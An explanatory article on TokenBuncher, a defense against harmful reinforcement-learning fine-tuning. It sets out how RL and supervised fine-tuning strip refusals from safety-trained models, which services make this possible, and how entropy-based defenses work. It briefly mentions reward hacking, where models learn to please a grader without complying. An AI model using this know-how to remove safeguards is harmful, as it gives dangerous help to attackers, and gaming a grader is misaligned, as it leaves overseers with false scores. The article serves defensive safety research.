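# TokenBuncher and the threat of harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

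## What is harmful reinforcement-learning fine-tuning?

Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a safety-trained language model so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. The best-studied form uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate answers that the attacker supplies. An attacker can also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers routinely use RL to make models better at mathematics or programming. If the grader rewards harmful answers, the same procedure gradually makes the model refuse less.

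TokenBuncher is a defense against harmful reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning that makes a model's responses to harmful requests nearly deterministic. Weitao Feng, Lixu Wang and colleagues posted it as a preprint in August 2025 and published it in November 2026 at CCS, the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on computer and communications security. They call attacks that use supervised fine-tuning Harmful-SFT and attacks that use RL Harmful-RL, and they argue that Harmful-RL is more effective.

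### Why later training can undo a refusal

In pre-training, developers fit a language model to an enormous body of text until it can assign a sensible probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Whatever the text contains, including a good deal of chemistry and computer security, leaves traces in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output.

In later safety training, developers train the model on examples of refusals, or give it a higher score for refusing a dangerous request than for complying. This adjusts the model's weights until a refusal is by far the most likely response to such a request, but it does not necessarily erase the alternatives.

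In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI illustrate how much capability can remain in a model trained to refuse. They studied gpt-oss shortly before the company released it as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download and retrain its parameters. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the safety-trained model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, while the expert baseline was about 20%. After RL that rewarded compliance and added practice in biology, the model scored above the expert baseline. The team attributes most of the improvement in biology to the end of the refusals and to a web-browsing tool, though some of it was new skill.

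Safety training also often changes a model only shallowly. Xiangyu Qi, Ashwinee Panda and colleagues found in 2024 that it acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. The model opens with something like an apology, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening. A small amount of further training can shift those first tokens back. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, either. In 2023 Qi, Yi Zeng and others bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by submitting ten adversarial examples through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service.

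### Copying answers and scoring them

Each training example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs a prompt with an answer, and the algorithm raises the probability of that answer token by token. An attacker therefore needs a set of harmful answers, and their quality limits the result, because a model that imitates vague or mistaken instructions will produce more of the same. Writing competent answers to the most dangerous questions takes expertise.

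Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning doesn't require example answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, customers upload prompts and define a grader that gives each response a numerical score. The cloud provider AWS promotes its version partly for needing little data. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026), a small set of prompts can replace a large training dataset. Scoring answers is also easier than writing them, since almost anyone can quickly tell whether a model has refused. But RL takes more computing time because the model has to generate several answers to a prompt before it can learn from that prompt. OpenAI warns customers that RL jobs tend to run longer than supervised ones.

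A filter on SFT data can catch harmful text before training begins. RL data doesn't include answers, and the model generates the harmful text during training, so only the prompts and the grader can be inspected beforehand.

### One step of reinforcement learning

A step starts with a single prompt. The model writes several answers to it, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers usually differ. Researchers call each answer a rollout. The grader then gives every rollout a score, or reward.

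Next comes the comparison. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an RL algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, a rollout's reward counts only in relation to the other rollouts for the same prompt. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each one:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. The first rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when it computes the standard deviation, which gives 1.5 and −0.5.)

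The update uses these numbers as weights. Leaving aside some safeguards against overly large steps, GRPO moves the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | q)

where π(yᵢ | q) is the probability that the model assigns to rollout yᵢ after prompt q, and ∇ marks the change in the parameters that would raise its logarithm fastest. The rollout with the positive advantage becomes more likely and the other three less likely. Most RL training also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and it helps to preserve the model's other skills.

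If all four rollouts earn the same reward, whether four zeros or four ones, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes only the KL penalty to the update. OpenAI likewise tells its customers that RL will not help a model that already scores at the very top or bottom of the scale, and that a model with a 0% success rate cannot improve through RL.

If a model refused a harmful request in every rollout and the grader scored all the refusals alike, the rewards would provide no training signal. Actual safety training doesn't make refusal that consistent. If a model complies with some request one time in fifty, a group of four rollouts will include a compliant answer about 8% of the time, and that answer will receive a large positive advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation makes matters worse for a defender, because even a small difference between rollouts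 can cause a full-sized update. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0.

### Entropy, or how much the rollouts can differ

How often rollouts disagree depends on how the model spreads its probability over the possible outputs. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The sum runs over the possible outputs, pᵢ is the probability of each, and the natural logarithm gives the result in units called nats. If a model chooses between two outputs with probabilities of 70% and 30%, its entropy is 0.61 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two outputs. The entropy is 0.008 nats if the probabilities are 99.9% and 0.1%.

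If one of those two outputs is a refusal and the other is compliance, the difference matters a lot to an attacker. In groups of four answers, the 70/30 model produces a mixture of refusals and compliance about three times in four, while the 99.9/0.1 model does so about once in 250 groups. In its other groups, all four answers are the same type, so there is nothing for RL to compare.

A language model makes a new choice at every token, from a vocabulary of many thousands, so researchers usually average the entropy over the tokens of a response. Responses can still vary when this average is low. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 99.9% at each of a hundred positions, nearly one rollout in ten will contain at least one other token. Most of these changes would be harmless rewordings of a refusal, but a defense that relies on low entropy, as TokenBuncher does, has to push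 it very low.

### Who can carry out the attack

Anyone with suitable hardware and free RL software can carry out harmful RL fine-tuning on an open-weight model. Commercial services remove the need to own the hardware, and the range of these services changed considerably during 2026.

OpenAI is phasing out fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers can't start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The only model it offered for RL, o4-mini, was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, so its RL service has probably ended in practice already. Microsoft listed RL fine-tuning of o4-mini on its Foundry platform in mid-2026. It also listed RL fine-tuning of GPT-5 for invited customers, an option it had announced in May.

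Services for open-weight models have grown in the meantime. AWS added gpt-oss and Qwen models to its Bedrock service in February. A month later it extended RL on a second platform, SageMaker AI, to 12 more models, the largest of which is gpt-oss-120b (AWS, *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models*, 2026). The American company Thinking Machines Lab offers models of between 4 billion and 1 trillion parameters through its Tinker service, and customers write their own training loop and rewards (*One Year of Tinker*, 2026). Together AI's *Together Post-Training* is a similar product for models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

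The operator of a fine-tuning service keeps some control over what its customers do. OpenAI, for instance, automatically screens training data before a job can proceed. When the hosted model is open-weight, however, the host has that control, and the developer who did the safety training may have none.

Feng and colleagues consider an attacker who starts from a safety-trained model and runs RL on it with harmful prompts and a reward for harmful answers. The attacker wants to end the model's refusals while keeping its reasoning and general ability intact, so that its help is useful. In their own tests, RL attacks on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters took between 1.33 and 1.83 GPU-hours each. An attacker could also get a model without refusals by instruction-tuning a raw pre-trained model, but teams that built assistants this way used between 500 and 2,560 GPU-hours, which Feng and colleagues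 put at roughly 270 to 1,400 times as much. That ratio mixes different chips and model sizes, so only its order of magnitude is meaningful, but it does explain why an attacker would start from a finished model.

Their defender trains the model before release and has a collection of harmful prompts similar but not identical to the attacker's. The defender succeeds if harmful RL becomes too slow for a realistic budget, or if the model's abilities collapse as it stops refusing. When the model is offered through a fine-tuning service, the defender can also repair or replace the safeguards at any time. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot patch downloaded copies or control how people train them.

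Defending an open-weight model is harder than defending against a single attacker, because anyone who breaks the defense can post the resulting model, and everyone else can download it without training anything. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. A built-in defense therefore has to hold against the most capable person who attacks it.

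### Where the worry came from

The idea of using RL to undo safety training predates TokenBuncher. Developers commonly train models for safety with RL from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. In *Defending against reverse preference attacks is difficult* (2024), Domenic Rosati, Giles Edkins and colleagues reversed the preferences so that harmful answers earned the reward, and found that safety-trained models readily learned to produce them. Defenses that let the defender control the training objective during the attack worked well, but those built into the weights beforehand, the only kind that can protect a downloaded model, did worse.

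Developers had usually judged an open-weight release by how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, which appeared in the same month as the TokenBuncher preprint, Wallace and colleagues argued that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. They therefore tried to measure the most dangerous version of gpt-oss that such an attacker could make. They assumed a far better-resourced adversary than the one in the TokenBuncher paper, with technical expertise, strong RL infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

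The refusals were easy to remove. A further stage of RL that rewarded compliance brought the refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. The team then used RL to make the model as capable as they could in biology and cybersecurity. In biology, it beat o3, OpenAI's closed reasoning model from April 2025, by one point on one of the company's internal tests and scored below it on the rest. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 throughout and solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

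That reassurance covers only what gpt-oss could do. The model's safeguards barely slowed the team down. The reassurance is also specific to the time of the study. OpenAI withdraws o3 from its programming interface on December 11, 2026, and the study did not cover open-weight models released after gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were small and their tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got further. They expected that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace, and that safe releases would then probably require new methods, such as ways to stop users from tuning a model toward certain tasks.

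## Does reinforcement learning remove safeguards more effectively than supervised fine-tuning?

Feng and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on three open-weight models with roughly 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B). They attacked each model with SFT at three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights) and once with RL, using GRPO. Both kinds of attack used similar amounts of computing, less than two GPU-hours. RL produced more harmful models than SFT, though sometimes only slightly, and had a clearer advantage in preserving the models' capabilities.

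### How they measured harm

The test requests came from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two public collections of requests that a safe model should refuse. The Harmful Score is the percentage of responses that a classifier judges unsafe. To choose the classifier, Feng and colleagues had people label 480 responses and checked which automatic method best matched their labels. The best match came from the model BeaverDam-7B when it was given only the response, without the request.

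The Harmful Score treats a vague harmful answer and a detailed one alike, so the team added a Judge Score, assigned by another language model. A response scores 0 if it is incoherent, refuses the request or could not work in the real world. Other responses score from 1 to 10 according to how much they would help the person asking.

The two measures can disagree widely. After the RL attack, Qwen2.5-7B had a Harmful Score of 45% on HarmBench but an average Judge Score of 9.04. Since the maximum Judge Score is 10, at least 90% of the responses must have scored above zero, indicating some compliance. The judge's scoring was also lenient before the attack, averaging 4.20 when the classifier flagged fewer than 8% of responses. The true rate of compliance probably lies between the two measures.

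### The results for Qwen2.5-7B

GSM8K, in the last column, is a set of school mathematics problems in words.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful Score on HarmBench | Harmful Score on StrongREJECT | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 7.8% | 5.8% | 89.4% |
| Most harmful SFT run | 44.0% | 68.1% | 49.4% |
| RL | 45.0% | 78.6% | 89.2% |

The two attacks nearly tie on HarmBench. The benchmark has 400 requests of this kind, so a difference of one percentage point is four responses, which chance alone could produce because the models sample their answers at random. The gap on StrongREJECT is about 33 responses out of 313, which is harder to attribute to chance, but it depends on the RL algorithm. With three alternatives to GRPO, Feng and colleagues got between 42.8% and 45.5% on HarmBench and between 70.0% and 79.9% on StrongREJECT, so the weakest RL results were about the same as those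 for SFT.

The difference is far larger in mathematics, where SFT lowered the model's score by 40 points and RL lowered it by 0.2. An attacker who wants help with any task that requires reasoning would clearly prefer the RL model. The pattern also held with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a method that uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights. With LoRA, the mathematics score was 87.8% after RL and 35.0% after the more harmful of two SFT runs.

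In the August 2025 preprint, which covered only two SFT learning rates, the damage to the models' capabilities differed between models. Qwen2.5-3B's mathematics score fell from 81.0% to 33.6% after the more harmful SFT run and to 78.8% after RL. Ministral-8B kept its GSM8K score under both attacks, but the more harmful SFT run lowered its score from 52.0% to 43.6% on MATH, a second set of mathematics problems, and from 43.4% to 23.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. RL left its MMLU-Pro score at 42.4%. RL's lead over SFT in harmfulness was also clearest on Ministral-8B, at 56.5% against 45.5% on HarmBench and 83.7% against 66.5% on StrongREJECT.

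### More willing, or more knowledgeable?

A model that complies with harmful requests may still know too little to be dangerous. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone cause serious harm. Many of its questions cover specialist knowledge that a student might ask about, and safety-trained models often answer them. Feng and colleagues therefore had a language model reword each question to state a malicious purpose without changing the correct answer. They kept only the questions that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged and named the result WMDP-evil.

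Qwen2.5-7B scored 15% on WMDP-evil before the attack and 65% after RL. Much of this rise may come from a restored willingness to answer rather than new dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so a model that guessed every time would score about 25%. A score of 15% suggests that the model was refusing most of the questions, and a refusal earns no marks.

Results in the preprint allow a rough estimate of how much of the gain came from ending refusals. Before any attack, the same model averaged 59% on the plain version of WMDP, scoring 73% in biology, 52% in chemistry and 50% in cybersecurity. If it knew the answers to the reworded questions equally well, ending the refusals alone would have raised its WMDP-evil score to about 59%, accounting for 44 of the 50 points gained. The estimate is crude because the moderation filter changed the selection of questions and the three subjects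 may not have equal shares of the test. But the LoRA experiment also suggests that ending refusals explains most of the gain. SFT raised the WMDP-evil score to about 50% even though it badly damaged the model's mathematics, and RL raised it only slightly more, to 55%.

The preprint's results on plain WMDP are better evidence that RL can also add skill, because the model was already answering many of those questions. The attacks included training in each subject, and Feng and colleagues tested the models on held-out questions. RL raised accuracy from 73% to 78% in biology, from 52% to 62% in chemistry and from 50% to 67% in cybersecurity. These are gains of 4.7, 9.5 and 16.8 percentage points, which the preprint reports as relative increases of 6.4%, 18.2% and 33.4%. SFT lowered accuracy in biology and changed it by less than four points in the other two subjects.

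Some of RL's gain could come from the model making better use of its existing knowledge, or from practice with the multiple-choice format. Wallace and colleagues likewise attributed only part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology to new skill.

When the preprint's attacks combined training in a subject with training to stop refusing, SFT also largely failed to remove refusals. Its Harmful Scores on HarmBench stayed between 10.5% and 17.5%, while RL's reached 50% or more. Feng and colleagues conclude that RL can pursue both aims at once and SFT cannot, but poorly chosen SFT training examples could also explain the result.

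### Is the comparison fair?

SFT trains on the dataset's answers, while RL trains on the model's own, and the experiment did not control for any difference in quality between them. It therefore compares two sets of answers as well as two training methods. If the dataset's answers are worse than what Qwen2.5-7B would write once it stopped refusing, SFT will lower the model's answers to that quality, and a better dataset might narrow the gap between SFT and RL. The paper also gives two different sizes for the SFT dataset, which makes it harder to judge whether SFT had a fair chance.

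All the models in the main comparison are small. Feng and colleagues also attacked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL and got nearly the same Harmful Scores as for the 7-billion-parameter one (45.5% and 78.9%), but they report no SFT attack at that size.

RL has its own weakness, reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly with the grader without becoming dangerous. Feng and colleagues saw this in extreme cases, where the grader gave high scores to responses that people judged harmless. They therefore used a different model for the final evaluation, which reduces the problem but doesn't rule it out, because two automatic graders can make the same mistakes.

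Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *HarmRLVR*, published at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. They attacked five Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only when another language model gave the response the highest of five harmfulness ratings. RL succeeded on 96% of the test requests, compared with an average of 85% for SFT, and its success rate was higher on every model and both sets of requests. They also report that SFT models often kept their disclaimers, while RL models answered harmful requests as if they were routine questions.

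Their results on general ability are less favorable to RL's supposed advantage. Liu and colleagues averaged accuracy over GSM8K and two text-classification tests:

| Model | Before the attack | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.3% | 66.1% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.0% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.9% | 87.7% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 74.3% | 82.8% | 82.7% |
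| Qwen3-8B | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% |

SFT clearly damaged the two Llama models but barely affected the others. The result for Qwen2.5-7B is the most informative, because Feng and colleagues found that SFT lowered the same model's mathematics score by 40 points. A loss of that size on GSM8K alone would have lowered the three-test average by about 13 points, but the average fell by only 0.2. The heavy damage in the TokenBuncher paper must therefore depend at least partly on the training data and settings.

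RL is also not always the most harmful option. TamperBench, a benchmark that covers many more kinds of attack, found that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe. Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model on prompts designed to get around its refusals.

### Why reinforcement learning preserves other abilities

The damage that SFT did to Qwen's mathematics is known as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of a small Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with many different settings. As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas the SFT models' scores on those tests fell as they improved.

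Their explanation is that RL finds a solution close to the original model. One of their experiments used a toy task in which a small network sees a handwritten digit and must say whether it is even or odd. It may name any even digit for an even number, so there are many equally correct ways to respond. Suppose that the network sees an even digit and gives "4" a probability of 40%, "8" a probability of 10%, and the odd digits the remaining 50%. RL rewards both even answers. If it keeps their proportions and removes the errors, the network ends up with 80% for "4" and 20% for "8". An SFT dataset might happen to label every even digit "8", which would push the network to 100% for "8". Both networks are now always right, but they have moved different distances. The KL divergence of the new distribution p from the old one p₀ is

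KL(p ‖ p₀) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

The distance from the starting model is ln 2 (0.69 nats) for the RL solution and ln 10 (2.30 nats) for the SFT solution. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions and with a reward of either 0 or 1, RL converges to the always-correct solution with the smallest such distance.

The distance also predicted forgetting in their experiments. They measured it on the new task, in the opposite direction (from the old distribution to the new one), and it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well.

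In *HarmRLVR*, Liu and colleagues directly measured how far harmful training moves a model from the original. On harmful requests, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.18 after SFT and 0.03 after RL. On ordinary requests, it was 0.13 and 0.02. The RL model complied more even though it had moved less. This is consistent with the view that safety training is a shallow change, which RL can undo without moving the model far.

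If this account is right, whether SFT damages a model depends on the answers it copies, not on SFT itself. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by giving the toy network SFT labels chosen to keep it as close as possible to its starting point. The network then forgot even less than it did under RL. SFT on answers written by an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. These results strengthen the objection to the TokenBuncher comparison, in which the SFT answers came from a fixed dataset.

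Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of their tests. They attribute the result to RL training on the model's own current answers. SFT on answers collected once from the original model was not enough to prevent forgetting, but generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Their tests of old skills included refusing harmful requests, so RL on a harmless task tends to preserve a model's safeguards as well as its other abilities. In Harmful-RL, the reward is used to remove refusals, while RL's tendency to cause less forgetting protects the abilities that an attacker wants to keep.

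Joshi, Srebro and Malach dispute part of this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (November 2026). They argue that earlier studies chose SFT settings that were too aggressive. In a tool-use experiment, a gentler SFT run scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier performance. They also revisited the case where Chen and colleagues had found that SFT caused the most forgetting. With different settings, SFT matched RL on the new task and lost essentially none of the model's earlier performance.

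Joshi and colleagues also found that most of the forgetting affected tasks in which the model must write out an answer, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. Qwen2.5-7B shows the same pattern in the TokenBuncher preprint. After SFT, its GSM8K score fell by more than 40 points, but its score on the multiple-choice MMLU-Pro fell by less than two. The model may have lost the habit of working through a problem more than the knowledge needed to solve it. Ministral-8B doesn't fit this pattern, since the more harmful SFT run cut its MMLU-Pro score by 20 points and its MATH score by only 8.

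Feng and colleagues varied the SFT learning rate, and in the preprint even the gentler of two runs cut Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score to 48.6%. They did not report searching for SFT settings that would remove refusals while preserving ability, so the size of RL's advantage over a well-tuned SFT attack is unknown. Some advantage might remain. When Joshi and colleagues trained models on bar exam questions, a method that learns from the model's own answers, though it is not RL, beat carefully tuned SFT. It gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 elsewhere, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates without doing serious damage. If the same is true of RL, an attacker would need less trial and error to produce a model that is both compliant and capable.

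## How does TokenBuncher work?

Reinforcement learning can only learn from differences among the answers a model samples, and TokenBuncher aims to remove those differences on harmful requests. Before the model's release, Feng and colleagues train it to respond to a harmful request in almost the same way every time. They also scramble the probabilities of the alternatives, so that an attacker who overcomes the refusals ends up with a less capable model.

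### A limit on the size of each update

Feng and colleagues prove that low entropy limits how much RL can change a model. Let J be the quantity that the attacker's training maximizes, which is the average reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for drifting away from the original model. Their Theorem 1 is

‖∇J‖ ≤ C √H̄

The left side is the length of the gradient, which the training algorithm uses to change the weights. H̄ is the entropy of the model's responses, averaged over prompts, and C is a constant. As the entropy approaches zero, the gradient must too.

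The theorem makes three assumptions. The first is that no reward exceeds a maximum, R_max, in absolute value. The second is that the model is still close to the original, so the logarithm of the ratio between a response's current and original probabilities stays within some limit κ. The third is that a small change in the weights can cause only a limited change, set by a constant L, in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

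The limits on reward and drift mean that no response can earn more than A = R_max + βκ once the penalty is included. The next step is to ask how a sampled response y pushes on the logits. The gradient of its log-probability is e_y − π, where π lists the probabilities of all possible responses and e_y has a 1 for y and a 0 for everything else. If the model was already almost certain to produce y, the two lists nearly match and the push is close to zero. Averaged over the model's own samples, the squared length of e_y − π is 1 − Σπᵢ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on the average of a product, then gives

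‖gradient with respect to the logits‖ ≤ A √(1 − Σπᵢ²)

Jensen's inequality implies that Σπᵢ² ≥ e^(−H), where H is the entropy. Therefore 1 − Σπᵢ² ≤ 1 − e^(−H) ≤ H, so the gradient with respect to the logits is at most A√H. Multiplying by L bounds the gradient with respect to the weights, and averaging over prompts gives the theorem, with C = L(R_max + βκ).

Because of the square root, the bound tightens slowly. Going from a 70/30 split between refusal and compliance to 99.9/0.1 cuts the entropy by a factor of 77 but the bound by a factor of only 9. The bound is also loose. If compliance earns a reward of 1 and refusal earns 0, the actual gradient with respect to the logits shrinks by a factor of about 210 in this example.

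Other researchers have independently reached similar results. *How to Allocate, How to Learn?* (2026) proves the same relationship for the choice of a single token. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) proves that, in a simplified model where training adjusts the logits directly, the gradient is at most twice the entropy summed over a response's tokens.

### What the theorem leaves out

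Theorem 1 limits the average update, but a single update can still be large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a compliant answer among three refusals gets the same large advantage however rarely the model complies. Even a model that refuses 99.9% of the time produces a mix of compliance and refusal in about one of every 250 groups of four answers. Many optimizers, including the widely used Adam, also rescale updates according to the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step.

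The theorem also treats a whole response as one choice, so it uses the entropy of the complete response, whereas TokenBuncher minimizes the average entropy per token. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, warn that researchers often call both quantities "policy entropy". The entropy of a complete response is the expected sum of the entropies at each token, so a response of 300 tokens averaging 0.01 nats each has about 3 nats in total. At 3 nats, 1 − e^(−H) is 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, and the theorem guarantees almost no protection. The defense could still work if nearly all the variation consisted of different wordings of a refusal, because a grader would score them much alike, but the theorem doesn't cover which responses vary.

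The theorem does not cover supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the attacker chooses the answer y instead of waiting for the model to sample it. If the model gives y a probability of 0.1%, e_y − π is near its maximum length, and the update pushes the model strongly toward y. Making refusals more certain therefore does not weaken the first steps of an SFT attack and can strengthen them.

### Why minimizing entropy directly fell short

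Feng and colleagues first tried a simpler defense. They had the model respond to harmful prompts, computed the average entropy per token, and adjusted the weights to reduce that entropy. With this defense, an RL attack still raised Qwen2.5-7B's Harmful Score on StrongREJECT from 0% to 42.5%, though that was well below the undefended model's 78.6% after an attack.

To find out why, they looked at the scores the attacker's grader gave during the first ten training steps. The attacker's prompts differed from the defender's, and on some of these unfamiliar prompts the model still gave varied answers. A few of those answers were harmful, which was enough for RL to amplify them.

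More training data would help only with the prompts it covered. Feng and colleagues also considered preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response over another, but saw no obvious way to choose the response the model should avoid. They decided to use RL for the defense as well.

### Entropy as a reward

During the defender's training, the model generates four rollouts for each harmful prompt. Each rollout's reward is the negative of its average entropy per token, so the most predictable rollout gets the highest reward. If the four averages are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 nats, GRPO converts the rewards into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update then makes the first two rollouts more likely and the other two less likely.

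Direct minimization makes the model more certain of its choices within the responses it happens to write, while the entropy reward also changes which responses it writes. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that Agarwal and colleagues used both methods in 2025 to improve reasoning. Feng and colleagues argue that RL explores a wider range of responses and therefore generalizes better to unfamiliar prompts. Exploration may not be the whole explanation, since direct minimization also used the model's own responses, but the difference in results is large. With the entropy reward and no Token Noiser, Qwen2.5-7B's Harmful Scores after an attack were 1.3% on HarmBench and 2.2% on StrongREJECT.

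This reward favors whatever response the model is already most certain about, whether or not it is safe. For a harmful request, that response is a refusal only because of earlier safety training. If the model tends to comply with some harmful request, the reward could make compliance more certain. The paper's results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with weak safeguards, fit this concern. Its Harmful Score on HarmBench was 24.8% before the defense, 12.5% after it, and 11.5% after an attack on the defended model. TokenBuncher blocked the attack, but the model kept about half of its original Harmful Score.

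A model can also reach very low entropy by writing nonsense. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), RL with low entropy as the only reward soon led a small Qwen model to answer every prompt with the same character. TokenBuncher therefore needs a way to preserve the rest of the model's behavior. Feng and colleagues combine 10,000 harmful prompts with 800 ordinary questions, and on the ordinary questions they reward the model for staying close to the original, as measured by KL divergence. They found that the defended 7B model's entropy on creative tasks closely matched the original's.

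### Does low entropy stop reinforcement learning?

Most research on entropy in RL concerns mathematics and programming, where developers want to keep entropy high enough for the model to go on finding new solutions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H with

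R = −a e^H + b

where a and b are constants. In their runs, performance rose as entropy fell, and it reached a ceiling of b − a when the entropy ran out. This agrees with the idea that RL uses up entropy as it learns. But those models reached low entropy by getting better at the task, whereas TokenBuncher imposes it before the attack begins. The formula doesn't show whether a model can learn a new behavior from that starting point.

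Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence closer to the defender's situation in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*. They found that runs with low entropy throughout gave worse results, while a drop in entropy only in the last steps made little difference. Models whose entropy they had preserved were also easier to train on a new task afterward.

Yet the amount of entropy is a poor guide to what a model can do. Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen models with six RL methods and found that the methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. One method drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still scored 61% and 71% on mathematics problems. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that entropy also depends on clipping, a common rule that limits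 how far an update can change a token's probability, so a fall in entropy doesn't prove that the model has learned something.

In a failed run in the study by Yu and colleagues, the model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Nearly every rollout was failing by then, so the rollouts in most groups earned the same reward and the model had little to learn from. TokenBuncher aims to put an attacker in the same position. It lowers entropy only as a means of preventing rollouts from earning different rewards.

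TokenBuncher's reduction in entropy can be reversed. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, showed that raising a token's logit lowers the entropy H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and raises it if the probability is below. If the model puts 99.9% probability on refusing and 0.1% on complying, that threshold is 99.2%. Rewarding the refusal therefore makes the model more certain, but rewarding a rare compliant answer raises the entropy and makes the next compliant answer easier to find. Cui and colleagues describe the same effect in *Recipe* (2025), a guide to using their method with the RL software verl.

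Clipping slows this process. Petrenko and colleagues proved that if clipping keeps every token's probability within, say, 20% of its previous value, an update can't raise the entropy at any position by more than 20%. A hundredfold increase would take at least 26 such updates. But these increases compound, so low entropy by itself may only delay an attacker who has found something to reward.

### Scrambling the alternatives

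The Token Noiser is meant to counter an attacker who gets past that delay. Training for low entropy pushes nearly all the probability onto one token at each position, but it mostly preserves the ranking of the others. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 99.9%, a token that would begin a compliant answer has 0.09%, and all the rest share 0.01%. Wang and colleagues showed that when training lowers one token's logit, the probability it loses goes to the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. If an attack cuts the refusal token to 50%, the compliant token rises to 45%, and the model regains its old ability to comply.

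The Token Noiser changes the ranking. For every token except the leading one, y*, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, then divides by the total so that the numbers z̃ add up to 1. It trains the model toward a target in which y* has a probability of 1 − λ and the others share λ according to the random numbers. The loss, summed over the positions t in a response, is

L = −Σₜ [(1 − λ) log p(y*ₜ) + λ Σ z̃ᵧ log p(y)]

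where the inner sum runs over every token except y*. Feng and colleagues keep this separate from the reward because one score for a whole response can't easily direct changes to thousands of individual tokens.

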